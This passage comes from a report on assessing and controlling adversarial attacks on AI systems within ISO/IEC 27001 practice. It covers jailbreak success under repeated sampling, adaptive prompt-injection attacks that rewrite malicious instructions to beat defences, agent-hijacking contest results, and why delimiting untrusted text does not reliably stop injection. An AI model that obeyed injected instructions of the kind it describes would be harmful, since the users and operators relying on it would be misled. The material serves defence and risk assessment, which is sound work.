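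The formula predicts much more than 80%. With *p* = 0.57, the chance that all 25 attempts fail is less than one in a billion. But 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose four of the tasks had each succeeded 71.25% of the time and the fifth never, which also gives an average of 57% for one attempt. After 25 attempts, the four easier tasks would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth would not, so the average would be 80%. These rates are invented, and CAISI says only that the real rate for stealing data is low. The formula overestimates the average whenever difficulty varies, because extra attempts add little to tasks that already succeed and may not be enough for the hard ones.

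Averaging success rates across tasks can also obscure most of the risk. If the harmless email succeeds 90% of the time and causes a loss of €10, while the ransom attack succeeds 10% of the time and causes a loss of €100,000, the average success rate is 50%, but the expected loss per attempt is €9 for the email and €10,000 for the ransom attack. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately, and singles out the malicious script because it succeeded often and could enable many other attacks.

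### Predicting the effect of many attempts

A company can rarely afford to try every attack thousands of times, but an attacker with a script can. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result from fewer attempts. They study jailbreaks of language models, using a list of harmful requests. Each request *i* has its own probability of success *θᵢ*, and the researchers assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is approximately

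1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter *α* determines how quickly repeated attempts pay off. If it is small, many requests are almost impossible to jailbreak, and progress is slow.

The table shows this model with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation. These values give an average success rate of 9.1% for one attempt.

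| Attempts per request | Every request equally difficult | Difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 25 | 91% | 56% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 89% |

A team that used the simple formula would conclude that every request succeeds within 100 attempts, when about a quarter would still fail. Testing only once would give a success rate of 9%, which is even further from what a persistent attacker could achieve.

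The researchers fitted their statistical model to the results of 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. Either figure would be good enough for a risk register. The fitted values apply only to one set of requests, one attack, one AI model and one judge (the software that decides whether an answer is harmful), so a company would have to repeat the process after replacing its AI model.

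A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts. The team should check successes that appear only after many attempts before treating them as real.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all *k* attempts succeed, which happens with probability *pᵏ* if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. An attack that works 80% of the time scores 33% for five attempts on this measure, although the chance of at least one success is more than 99.9%. The stricter measure shows how reliable an attack is, which matters to somebody who wants to sell it or who gets one chance with each of many victims. But it would badly understate the danger from a fraudster who can keep trying until one payment passes.

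The number of attempts to assume when rating likelihood depends on query limits and detection. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *d* of getting the attacker caught and blocked, and the attacker otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before being caught is *p*/(*p* + *d*). If *p* and *d* are both 2%, this chance is 50%. Raising *d* to 18% reduces it to 10%, even though the model itself is no more resistant.

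### When the attacker finds a better attack

Attackers can improve their odds by developing new attacks as well as by repeating old ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on the same agent using some of the office tasks, then tested them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they weren't designed for them.

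The 11% was accurate for an old attack but a poor estimate of *p* for an attacker willing to do some work. A low result on a public benchmark may show only that the model's developers have defended it against the attacks in that benchmark. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* supports this with newer tests of defences on five models. A language model repeatedly rewrote the malicious instructions to get past each defence, and these attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones. The method is cheap to run and needs no access to the weights.

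The January 2025 figures describe a model that is now two years old, so a risk register for a current agent should not reuse them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later contest in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026), of the host company Gray Swan, counted 464 participants and more than 272,000 attempts. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

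That is less alarming than it sounds, because 272,000 attempts are about 21,000 per model, and an attack with a one in 10,000 chance of success would probably have worked at least once in that many tries. The differences between models are more useful to a risk assessor. CAISI reports that models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. A company considering a less resistant model should therefore take successful attacks on a more resistant one seriously.

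The contest also produced no estimate of *F*, because its participants were invited to attack. A company's agent may attract many more attackers or none.

### Rating feasibility with FRAME

*FRAME* presents a largely automated way to rank attacks on a particular system. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the model, about what one chosen attacker can do, and about how serious different kinds of damage would be. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to fit the system, so the owner does not need to know about adversarial machine learning. The score for each attack comes from five steps:

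1. Multiply the scores, from 0 to 1, for the conditions the attack requires. If changing inputs scores 0.8 and seeing the model's answers scores 0.5, the result is 0.4.
2. Take the logarithm and rescale it, so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. Multiply by the success rate that published papers report for similar attacks on similar systems.
4. Do this separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign, and combine the results as 1 − (1 − *L*₁)(1 − *L*₂), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the two likelihoods.
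5. Multiply by the impact and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in prominent journals and conferences. GPT-4o extracted them, with an average accuracy of 0.8 across 50 records checked by hand. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. If no record matches the system closely, the method uses less similar ones and gives them less weight.

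One test case was a model that ranks product reviews in an online shop, with an attacker who poses as a buyer. Trial-and-error evasion, in which the attacker submits variations of a review and watches which ones appear near the top, scored highest at 5.984. An attack that slows the system down scored 2.849, and model extraction 2.682. This order is plausible, and the shop's staff agreed with it.

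*FRAME*'s "likelihood", however, does not estimate how often anyone attacks. Two shops with the same questionnaire answers would get the same score, even if one received fake reviews every day and the other had never seen any. The score covers *p* and *L*, and *p* may be too high because researchers seldom publish attacks that fail.

If the team does the rescaling in the second step separately for each system, as the description suggests, the scores can be used to rank attacks on one system but not to tell which of two systems is in more danger. The most feasible attack gets a 1 whether the system is well protected or open. The least feasible attack gets a 0 even if it is fairly easy.

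Two of the formulas also need correcting. The printed formula for impact multiplies terms (1 − severity), so the result falls as the damage gets worse, although the researchers say it should rise. They presumably meant one minus that product. To show the effect of retraining a model to resist attacks, they multiply the old score by the attack's new success rate, but the old score already includes the old success rate. If retraining lowers the rate from 80% to 30%, a score of 6 should fall to 2.25. Their method gives 1.8, which makes the defence look better than it is.

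The validation covered six real systems, more than is usual for such methods. Three experts rated the accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average. However, they saw the scores before judging them, which makes agreement more likely. The validation would have been more convincing if they had ranked the attacks before seeing the scores. The experts also recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, which would account for the effect of query limits and monitoring.

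### Counting reported incidents

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) bases likelihood on past incidents. It sorts reports from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups and gives each group a likelihood *ℓ* from 0 to 5 according to how its incident count ranks among the others. Prompt injection, with 42 incidents, gets a 5, while adversarial inputs (the paper's term for evasion), with 17, get a 2.

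They multiply the likelihood by an impact *I* of up to 5, divide by the maximum of 25 and put the result through a curve:

*U* = 1 − *e*^(−3*ℓI*/25)

The final score is a weighted sum of *U* and five ratings between 0 and 1. These ratings cover the sensitivity of the context (*C*), the level of regulation and oversight (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), public exposure (*E*) and the risk left after controls (*R*):

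score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

For a general-purpose chatbot, the five system-wide ratings alone add 0.438 to the score. A vulnerability with a likelihood of zero still gets 0.438, and one with the highest likelihood and impact gets only 0.770. No vulnerability in this chatbot can reach the top of the scale's five tiers, which starts at 0.85, or the bottom one, which ends at 0.30. These ratings make up so much of the score that the differences between attacks nearly disappear. Prompt injection, data poisoning, leaks of personal data and deepfakes all get 0.756.

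The oversight rating, *G*, is meant to reflect how strictly a system is regulated. As defined, however, it is higher for a company whose AI management is open to outside audit than for one that merely documents its processes. A higher *G* means a higher risk score, so a company could raise its risk score by improving its management.

The incident counts are weak evidence for *F* because they have no denominator, so 17 incidents could come from 100 systems under attack or from a million. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents go unreported and that some regions and sectors are missing. They describe more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts in their table add up to 624. Classifying incidents also takes a lot of judgement. Apruzzese and colleagues had found no case of adversarial examples in the same database by early 2023. Later incidents may explain part of the difference, but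 the two groups probably also used different criteria.

Huwyler's more recent sample contains little evidence about attacks on models. Of 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, 81 were misuse (which includes prompt injection as well as deepfakes), 36 were unreliable outputs and seven concerned the supply chain. The other six domains, which include poisoning, evasion, privacy attacks and model theft, had nine incidents combined, too few for a bank to estimate how often someone will try to poison its credit model.

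### Scoring the defences instead

Breier and colleagues avoid having to estimate how often attacks happen by scoring how well an organisation protects its assets. Their calculation comes from multiple-criteria decision making, a set of techniques for comparing options against several criteria, rather than from ISO/IEC 27005. They use a simple version that adds up weighted scores.

Each control gets a weight from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity and availability, before and after an incident. It also gets a number from 0 to 5 for how much it helps a particular asset. The control's share of the protection is the product of these two numbers divided by the total of the products for all controls. In the paper's invented example, two controls protect the confidentiality of the first asset. Their products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 5 = 20, so their shares are 17% and 83%. If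 the first control is fully in place and the second is half in place, the asset's protection score is about 58%.

Because the shares always add up to 100%, a short list of controls can produce a high score. In the example, the most valuable asset has one control for confidentiality, rated only 1 out of 5 for how much it helps, but the asset's protection score is 100% once that control is fully in place. Adding a second useful control to the list would lower the score until the organisation implemented it.

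The method also recommends how much to spend, using an assumed curve for the cost of each control. For a single control, the recommended level is always 75% of full implementation, whatever the control costs and however much it protects. The recommended levels for the three controls in the example are 80%, 70% and 70%, so the assumed curve probably determines most of the recommendation.

Breier and colleagues did not test the framework on a real organisation. The framework could still help a team find assets that have no controls, but a protection score is not a risk level, because a poorly protected model causes no more loss than a perfectly protected one if nobody attacks either.

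### Estimating losses in money

Huwyler's proposal includes all three factors. The team turns a threat into a specific scenario, such as an outsider using prompt injection through a programming interface, and estimates a range for its frequency and its cost. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges thousands of times to show how large the yearly loss could be. The team represents controls as reductions in frequency or loss. The organisation can set aside a reserve large enough to cover the loss in 95% of simulated years.

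This structure is right, but Huwyler gives no worked example with a loss figure, and the taxonomy does not supply the frequencies. For rare attacks, the reserve depends heavily on them. Suppose a successful poisoning attack would cost a bank €500,000. If the bank expects one every five years on average, there is an 18% chance of at least one in any year, and the 95% reserve is €500,000. If it expects one every 25 years, about 96% of years pass without a loss, and the reserve is zero. The bank probably won't know which frequency is closer to the truth. A 95% reserve can therefore mislead for poisoning, which Huwyler describes as rare but costly.

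### Vulnerability scores

Security teams already have a standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its factors include whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score measures severity, not risk, so it does not include *F* either.

CVSS suits some weaknesses in AI systems very well, such as hidden code in a model file, but it suits evasion and prompt injection less well. It rates attack complexity only as low or high, so an injection that works 5% of the time could get the same rating as one that works 95% of the time. It also has no field for the number of attempts. Muhammad and colleagues add that CVSS scores do not cover a model's whole life cycle, during which its behaviour can drift.

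One adapted scoring method uses CVSS categories to rate technical exposure. For example, a model that outsiders can reach over a network gets a rating of 0.70 to 0.80. But technical exposure has a weight of only 0.10, so moving from the bottom to the top of this range changes the final score by 0.01. A team would do better to use CVSS only for flaws in the surrounding software and, for weaknesses in the model, to record the attack, the number of attempts and the success rate.

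### Whether a ranking is enough

A score such as 5.984 is less precise than its three decimal places imply, because part of it comes from a questionnaire and part from papers about other systems. Simulation does not necessarily help. Muhammad and colleagues varied the likelihood and impact by only 10% in either direction and got a median of 0.7548 for prompt injection, with 90% of results below 0.7706. The range is narrow because the inputs varied so little. A likelihood based on an unknown share of all incidents could be wrong by a factor of ten.

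Rough scores may still put attacks in the right order. A team with money for three defences only has to know which three attacks are worst. In the review-ranking example, both kinds of evasion scored more than 5.5 and everything else less than 3, so moderate errors would not change which attack the shop should deal with first. Scoring also makes the team write down its assumptions, so colleagues can dispute them. According to Huwyler, the usual alternative, a grid of colours, gives arbitrary and inconsistent results.

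How attacks rank depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that was less successful on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A team that ranked them after one attempt would have prioritized the wrong method if its attackers could keep trying.

A team also cannot use a ranking alone to decide whether to accept a risk or whether a defence is worth its cost. The worst attack on one list may meet the organisation's acceptance criteria, while the tenth on another may not. Both decisions require at least a rough estimate of the size of each factor.

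A company can often manage without a precise value for *F*, the number of attempts a year, by calculating how large *F* would have to be to justify a defence. Suppose a filter costs €50,000 a year and lowers the success rate of disguised payments from 40% to 10%, and each successful payment costs the company €500. The filter prevents an average loss of €150 per attempt, so it pays for itself above about 333 attempts a year. The risk owner then only has to judge whether the company faces more attempts than that. If the fraud team estimates several thousand from its records, the decision is easy even though the estimate is poor. If it estimates somewhere between 100 and 1,000, the company would learn more from investigating a sample of past payments than from testing the filter again.

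## Choosing controls and showing them to an auditor

Once the payment company decides to defend against disguised payments, it has to choose its controls and record them in its Statement of Applicability. An auditor will then ask for evidence that the controls are in place. Many of them already exist, because using a stolen password to copy the filter's weights is much like using one to copy any other file. Some exist but have the wrong settings for an attack on a model, and a few have no counterpart in Annex A.

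### Old controls, new settings and gaps

The OWASP AI Exchange is an open guide that is useful for sorting AI threats and defences. Its chapter *Threats through use* lists controls against attacks that work through a model's ordinary inputs and outputs, and compares each control with existing standards. The comparison dates from May 2024, more than two years before ISO/IEC 27090 appeared, so the entries marked "not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards" may be out of date. The comparison with ISO/IEC 27002 is still useful because that standard has not changed since 2022.

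| Control | Coverage in the standards, according to OWASP (May 2024) | What a team has to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Full, in ISO/IEC 27002 | Other defences against attackers who have permission to use the model |
| Logging and monitoring | Full, but without details of AI attacks | Inputs, outputs, model version, and patterns to look for |
| Rate limits | None in ISO/IEC 27002 | A limit low enough to hinder experiments |
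| Detection of odd or adversarial inputs | None in ISO/IEC standards | A detector suited to the model |
| Adversarial training | None in ISO/IEC standards | The whole control |

Access control protects model weights and training data the same way it protects other files. It is less effective against attacks made by using the model, because the attacker may be an authorised user.

Logging also carries over, at least in principle. OWASP recommends recording the input, date, time and user, and adding the output and model version so that staff can reconstruct an incident. But a NIST workshop in May 2026 found that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST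 now plans to examine how its guidance on managing logs should change. A log that shows who used a chatbot and when, but not what they typed, might satisfy an auditor and still be nearly useless for investigating a prompt injection.

Supplier management needs more specific contracts but no new kind of control, because ISO/IEC 27002 already covers security in supplier agreements and changes to suppliers' services. A company that rents a model can use those controls to ask for notice of a new model version, recent test results and timely incident reports.

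Rate limits are familiar to security teams too, but usually as protection against overload. Suppose the payment company lets each merchant submit 50 payments a second because its servers can handle that many. A fraudster who needs 1,000 attempts to get past the filter would finish in 20 seconds. OWASP recommends limiting access, preferably with a separate limit for each user, to hinder experimentation.

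Honest shops need to submit more than 50 payments a day, so the company can't lower the limit that far. It could limit rejections instead. If a busy shop submits 500 payments a day and the filter rejects 1% of them, the shop has about five rejections. A limit of 20 rejections a day would rarely affect it, but a fraudster who needs 300 failed attempts would take 15 days with one account, which gives the fraud team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone who opens many accounts, or who prepares payments on a substitute model and needs only a few attempts. If the Statement of Applicability says only "rate limiting: implemented", nobody can tell whether the company limits payments or rejections.

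Monitoring can also look for experiments directly. OWASP suggests checking whether each user's inputs include a series of small variations, or whether the model's confidence rises from one input to the next. Inputs spread evenly over everything the model accepts may point to model extraction. A simpler detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, such as a horse in front of a car trained to recognise only vehicles, pedestrians, cats and dogs. However, many unusual inputs are harmless, and an attacker can craft a malicious one that looks normal.

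For adversarial training, the company's testers would create disguised payments that pass the filter, label them as fraudulent, add them to the training data and retrain the filter. The filter then learns to reject payments like these. According to OWASP, this adds considerably to the cost of training, can make the model fit its training examples too closely, and may not help against new attacks.

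The same guide lists gradient masking as a way to make a model more robust. This technique makes the model's gradients less useful to an attacker, but the guide warns that it may not work against every attack. The attacks in the 2018 research on obfuscated gradients, discussed earlier, bypassed most of the defences of this type that the research examined. Being on a respected list is therefore not enough reason to choose a control.

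Poisoning checks have no close counterpart in ISO/IEC 27002 either, although its controls on access and changes help to protect the data. A common check is to have a second person review a random sample of labels. The chance that a sample contains at least one poisoned record follows the same formula as the chance of success in repeated attacks. If a contractor has altered 2% of the labels and the reviewer recognises every bad one, a sample of 100 gives an 87% chance of finding one. But according to Vassilev, poisoning about one record in 100,000 can be enough to cause failures. At that rate, a sample of 100 has a 0.1% chance of containing a poisoned record, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance. Reviewing samples is a good control against careless or clumsy tampering, but recording where each batch of data came from and limiting who can change it protect the company better against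 a careful attacker.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST is preparing more detailed sets of controls for AI, called overlays. Each overlay selects controls from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls used mainly by US federal agencies and their suppliers, and tailors them to one kind of system. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) proposed an introductory volume, NISTIR 8605, and four volumes of overlays covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. The outline gives sample entries for two business uses of predictive AI, maintaining equipment and screening job applications.

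NIST first matches the attacks in its taxonomy with controls in the catalogue, then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and finally tailors the selected controls to the use case. It assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic damage. NIST has asked for comments on that assumption.

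The assumption matters to an organisation that borrows controls from the overlays for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. ISO/IEC 27001 allows this, but Annex A is shorter and less detailed than the moderate baseline. An overlay may include an enhancement that strengthens a basic control without including the basic control itself, so an organisation that copies the enhancement may not have the control it is meant to strengthen.

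The three sample entries below concern access, scanning and threat modelling.

**AC-06, least privilege.** This control gives people and programs only the access they need. NIST extends it to models, training pipelines and AI agents, and suggests giving each pipeline and service its own identity. In the payment company, the service that answers merchants needs to read the filter's weights but not to change them or open the training data. With separate identities, someone who hijacks that service can't use it to poison the next version of the filter.

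For **RA-05 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning)**, NIST specifies scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the risk assessment. It says organisations should also consider machine learning libraries and model files. Scanning these is a sensible way to look for hidden code and outdated software, but it can't find the inputs that fool a model.

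**SA-11(02)** covers threat modelling and vulnerability analyses. The moderate baseline does not include this enhancement, so the overlay would add threat modelling for organisations that had implemented only the baseline. Developers would update their understanding of the threats from development through deployment, and track vulnerabilities in the model, data and tools.

NIST assumes that the methods for SA-11(02) are the same whether an organisation builds the model or buys it from a vendor. This is optimistic, because a company that rents a model can't inspect its training data or weights. The overlay's entry also has no prompt to state the attacker's knowledge, access or query limit, so a developer who reads only the overlay could leave the attacker out of the threat model. The entry does give identifiers for the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy, where a team can look up these assumptions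 about the attacker.

The outline contains 11 sample entries, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. NIST changes the discussion, which explains how to apply the control, in all 11 entries. It specifies a parameter in only one (RA-05) and doesn't change the wording of any requirement. These are only samples, and NIST lists 48 more controls for possible inclusion. But if the final overlays follow the same pattern, an auditor who checks only the requirements will check much the same things as before. The new material will help only if the auditor also reads the discussion and asks how the organisation used it.

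NIST has also invited proposals for controls that the catalogue lacks. Adversarial training is an obvious candidate, since none of the listed controls covers it by name. The closest is probably SA-15(01) on quality metrics, under which the organisation sets benchmarks for resilience against known attacks and does not deploy a model that misses them. The catalogue improves on Annex A in one respect by including an enhancement for differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record and so makes membership inference harder.

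The overlays are late. NIST originally aimed to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for NISTIR 8605 and the predictive AI volume to April to June 2026, and planned to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists the outline and an earlier concept paper but no public draft of either volume.

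The update on that date renamed NIST's project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's subject is the same, and NIST has not changed the documents it had already issued. A company that cites the overlays should use the document numbers, because its auditor may search for either name.

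### A control borrowed from database security

One sample entry, SI-03(08), covers detecting unauthorised commands. NIST recommends checking a model's input for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a field on a website, such as one for a customer's name. If the website inserts that text directly into a command, a search for one customer can become a request for all of them.

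One defence against this is to filter the input for quotation marks and SQL keywords, which catches many attacks but misses some. The better defence is to send the database the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a name, whatever it contains, and the injection fails.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because language models do not separate instructions from data. The operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved email all reach the model as one sequence of text. A developer can put markers around the email and tell the model not to obey anything inside them, but the markers are also text, and the model may ignore them. In the STRIDE-AI evaluation, markers and a second measure stopped most but not all of the attacks.

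Prompt injection is also harder to filter than SQL injection. SQL has a fixed grammar, so a program can recognise a command. But "Please send the March invoices to our new accountant" could be an ordinary request from the finance director or an attack hidden in a supplier's email, and a filter that looks only at the words can't distinguish the two.

NIST made its comparison in an outline for predictive AI, where it works better. A model that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings does not follow instructions, so a command in its input can do harm only if some other program runs it. Checking for such commands is ordinary good practice. The comparison would be misleading if NIST repeated it in the volume on generative AI, which it has yet to publish. The comparison is also based on the weaker of the two defences, the filter, which attackers can sometimes get round.

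A filter for suspicious instructions is still worth having in front of a language model. NIST points out that even a command that can't run is an attempt to get a response the attacker can use to refine the next attempt, so detecting it warns the defenders. But the Statement of Applicability should describe the filter only as a way to detect some attacks. The main protection has to come from restricting what a misled model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any email to a new address. The risk owner then accepts the residual risk knowing that some injections will get through.

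### The Cyber AI Profile and ETSI EN 304 223

The overlays specify controls, and NIST is writing a companion document on the results those controls should achieve. This document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these concerns attacks on models.

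For each outcome, the draft gives considerations specific to AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3. Where AI changes nothing, it uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). This helps a team see which of its controls it can leave unchanged. For the other outcomes, the draft's recommendations include covering evasion and poisoning in risk assessments, and verifying the origin and integrity of data as rigorously as those of software and hardware.

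Megas and colleagues also acknowledge that the weaknesses of AI systems tend to be harder to identify, verify and document than those of other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. An auditor can ask the payment company for a list of known weaknesses in its filter, but should therefore not expect the list to be complete.

NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May and planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. The project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* contains a law firm's warning that the profile could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs even though it is voluntary. This warning is speculative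 for a preliminary draft. A company that departs from the profile can protect itself with little effort by recording why.

ETSI EN 304 223 is already a published European standard. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and comes from ETSI, a standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. It was developed from a UK government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover a system from design to the end of its life. The last stage is easy to forget, but a company that retires a model and leaves a copy of the weights on an old server still carries most of the risk.

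For an organisation with an ISMS, EN 304 223 is a reasonable source of requirements while the NIST documents remain drafts. It does not replace prEN 18282 for providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act.

### Is ISO/IEC 27001 unsuitable for AI?

Some practitioners doubt that controls for AI belong in an ISO/IEC 27001 audit at all. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, report interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. One participant argued that organisations should not use ISO/IEC 27001 for AI, for these reasons:

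1. An audit describes one point in time.
2. The standard does not address threats specific to AI.
3. Nobody has updated it for AI, and nobody could in its current form.
4. ISO assessments don't prove anything mathematically.

Only two of the 15 participants were concerned that assessments such as ISO/IEC 27001 were insufficient for AI, while three found existing security measures sufficient for at least part of their AI systems. McCormack and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such assessments "are not seen as fit for purpose for AI systems". The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and did not include any machine learning engineers. The counts are therefore weak evidence either way, and the conclusion has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

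The first reason is right about audits but not about the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. If the payment company retrains its filter every quarter, a yearly visit coincides with one version in four. The standard still requires the company to reassess its risks after any significant change, so it can't wait for the auditor before looking at a new version.

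The word "significant" is the weak point, because a company could decide that quarterly retraining is routine and never reassess the filter after it. Defining the triggers in advance is better, and NIST's wording for RA-05 is a good start because it refers to changes in the model or pipeline. The company could add a new version from a supplier, a higher query limit, or the publication of an attack that works on similar models. This last trigger matters because a new attack can increase the risk from a model that hasn't changed.

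The second reason describes ISO/IEC 27001 accurately. Annex A has no control for adversarial training, and the standard doesn't mention evasion. But the standard doesn't list threats of any kind; the organisation has to identify its own risks, and it can add controls to those in Annex A. A company that relies on a fraud filter and leaves evasion out of its risk assessment has done the assessment badly. It can now look up such threats in ISO/IEC 27090.

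This reply depends on someone noticing the omission. An auditor who knows about evasion can ask why the risk register omits it, but others will probably accept the register. An AI system can therefore receive very different scrutiny in two audits against the same text. The objection is about what auditors and security teams know, so a longer Annex A would only partly fix it.

The third reason is partly wrong, because the 2022 edition reorganised the whole list of controls, which shows that the list can be updated. But no revision was under way in December 2025, so organisations will probably have to supply their own AI controls for some time.

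The fourth reason applies to every management standard. An auditor who checks that a company encrypts its laptops doesn't prove that the encryption is unbreakable. But the auditor can rely on years of public study of the encryption method, whereas nobody outside the company has studied its fraud filter. The company therefore has to produce its own evidence by attacking the filter and recording the results. Two of the participants wanted certifications that someone could validate with numbers, and attaching test results to the relevant controls would partly meet that request.

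An extract from the payment company's Statement of Applicability might look like this. The last column lists what the auditor would ask to see.

| Control | Source | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities for training and for answering merchants | Annex A, applied with the help of AC-06 | A hijacked service could alter training data | List of accounts and rights; date of the last review |
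| Limit of 20 rejected payments a day per merchant | Own design | Dishonest merchants can experiment on the filter | Current setting; list of merchants who reached the limit |
| Second review of a sample of labels | Own design | A contractor could poison the training data | Sample size; errors found; action taken |
| Retraining with disguised payments | OWASP AI Exchange | Known disguises pass the filter | Attack success rate before and after, with model version and date |

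An auditor can verify the first three rows with ordinary checks of accounts, settings and records. For the last row, the auditor can confirm that the company ran a test and kept the result, but judging whether the test was any good requires knowledge of machine learning.

McCormack and colleagues also report a complaint about incentives. Companies pay their auditors, and participants described discussions about compliance before the official findings were published, which gave the company a chance to fix problems off the record. Some employees received bonuses for obtaining a certificate. These incentives are a reason to be cautious about certificates in general, but they may do more harm with AI, because a customer can more easily recognise a lenient audit of disk encryption than one of a fraud filter.

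Better audit methods would help with both knowledge and leniency. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh among AI security priorities. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for a company that sells such audits, but the need is plausible without their endorsement.

The participant's argument supports only the conclusion that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is not evidence that a model resists attack. It does not justify keeping AI out of an organisation's ISMS, which would leave the weights, training data and service accounts without controls that work well for them.

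### Reading a certificate

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a certification body examined a management system, mostly by sampling, and found that it met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. That scope may not include the AI system. For example, a payment company could hold a valid certificate for its data centre and customer support while a separate team builds and runs the fraud filter outside the management system.

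Even if the filter is within the scope, the certificate doesn't show how often disguised payments get through. The standard allows the risk owner to accept a high residual risk if it meets the organisation's own criteria. Two companies with identical certificates could have filters that stop 95% and 40% of the same attacks.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers more AI-specific issues, including the assessment of impacts on people. It shows that the organisation has a process for identifying those impacts and deciding what to do about them, but not that a particular model is fair, safe or hard to attack. Neither certificate gives a provider the presumption of conformity with the AI Act that comes with harmonised standards.

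This is a problem for a customer whose supplier answers a question about its model with a certificate. Ten of the 15 participants in the interview study complained that they had to take third parties' compliance on faith. One explained that even visiting a data centre would not settle the matter, and that their company could not assure its clients about security it could not check.

The customer can learn more by asking for the documents behind the certificate. The scope statement shows whether the model is included. The Statement of Applicability shows whether the supplier has any controls beyond Annex A, and the date of the last risk assessment shows whether it predates the current model version. A supplier may refuse to share test results because they could help an attacker, but it can usually disclose what kind of attacker the testers imitated, how many attempts they made and how many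 succeeded. If it has no such figures, the customer should record the model's resistance to attack as unknown, whatever certificates the supplier holds.

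## Testing, and deciding how much resistance is enough

Suppliers that do have figures may have got them from very different kinds of test. One payment company may run a program that checks its servers for outdated software, while another gives two specialists three weeks to get fraudulent payments past its filter. Both can say they ran a security test and found nothing serious, but only the second has learned anything about its filter.

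### Four kinds of security test

A vulnerability scanner compares a system with a list of known flaws. This works if somebody has already described the flaw and a program can recognise it. A match counts as a finding, even if nobody could exploit the flaw in practice.

In a penetration test, testers try to exploit a system's weaknesses within a scope its owner has agreed to. To report a finding, they must demonstrate a path from a weakness to some damage, such as a copied database. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) treats this demand for evidence as a strength that tests of AI systems should keep.

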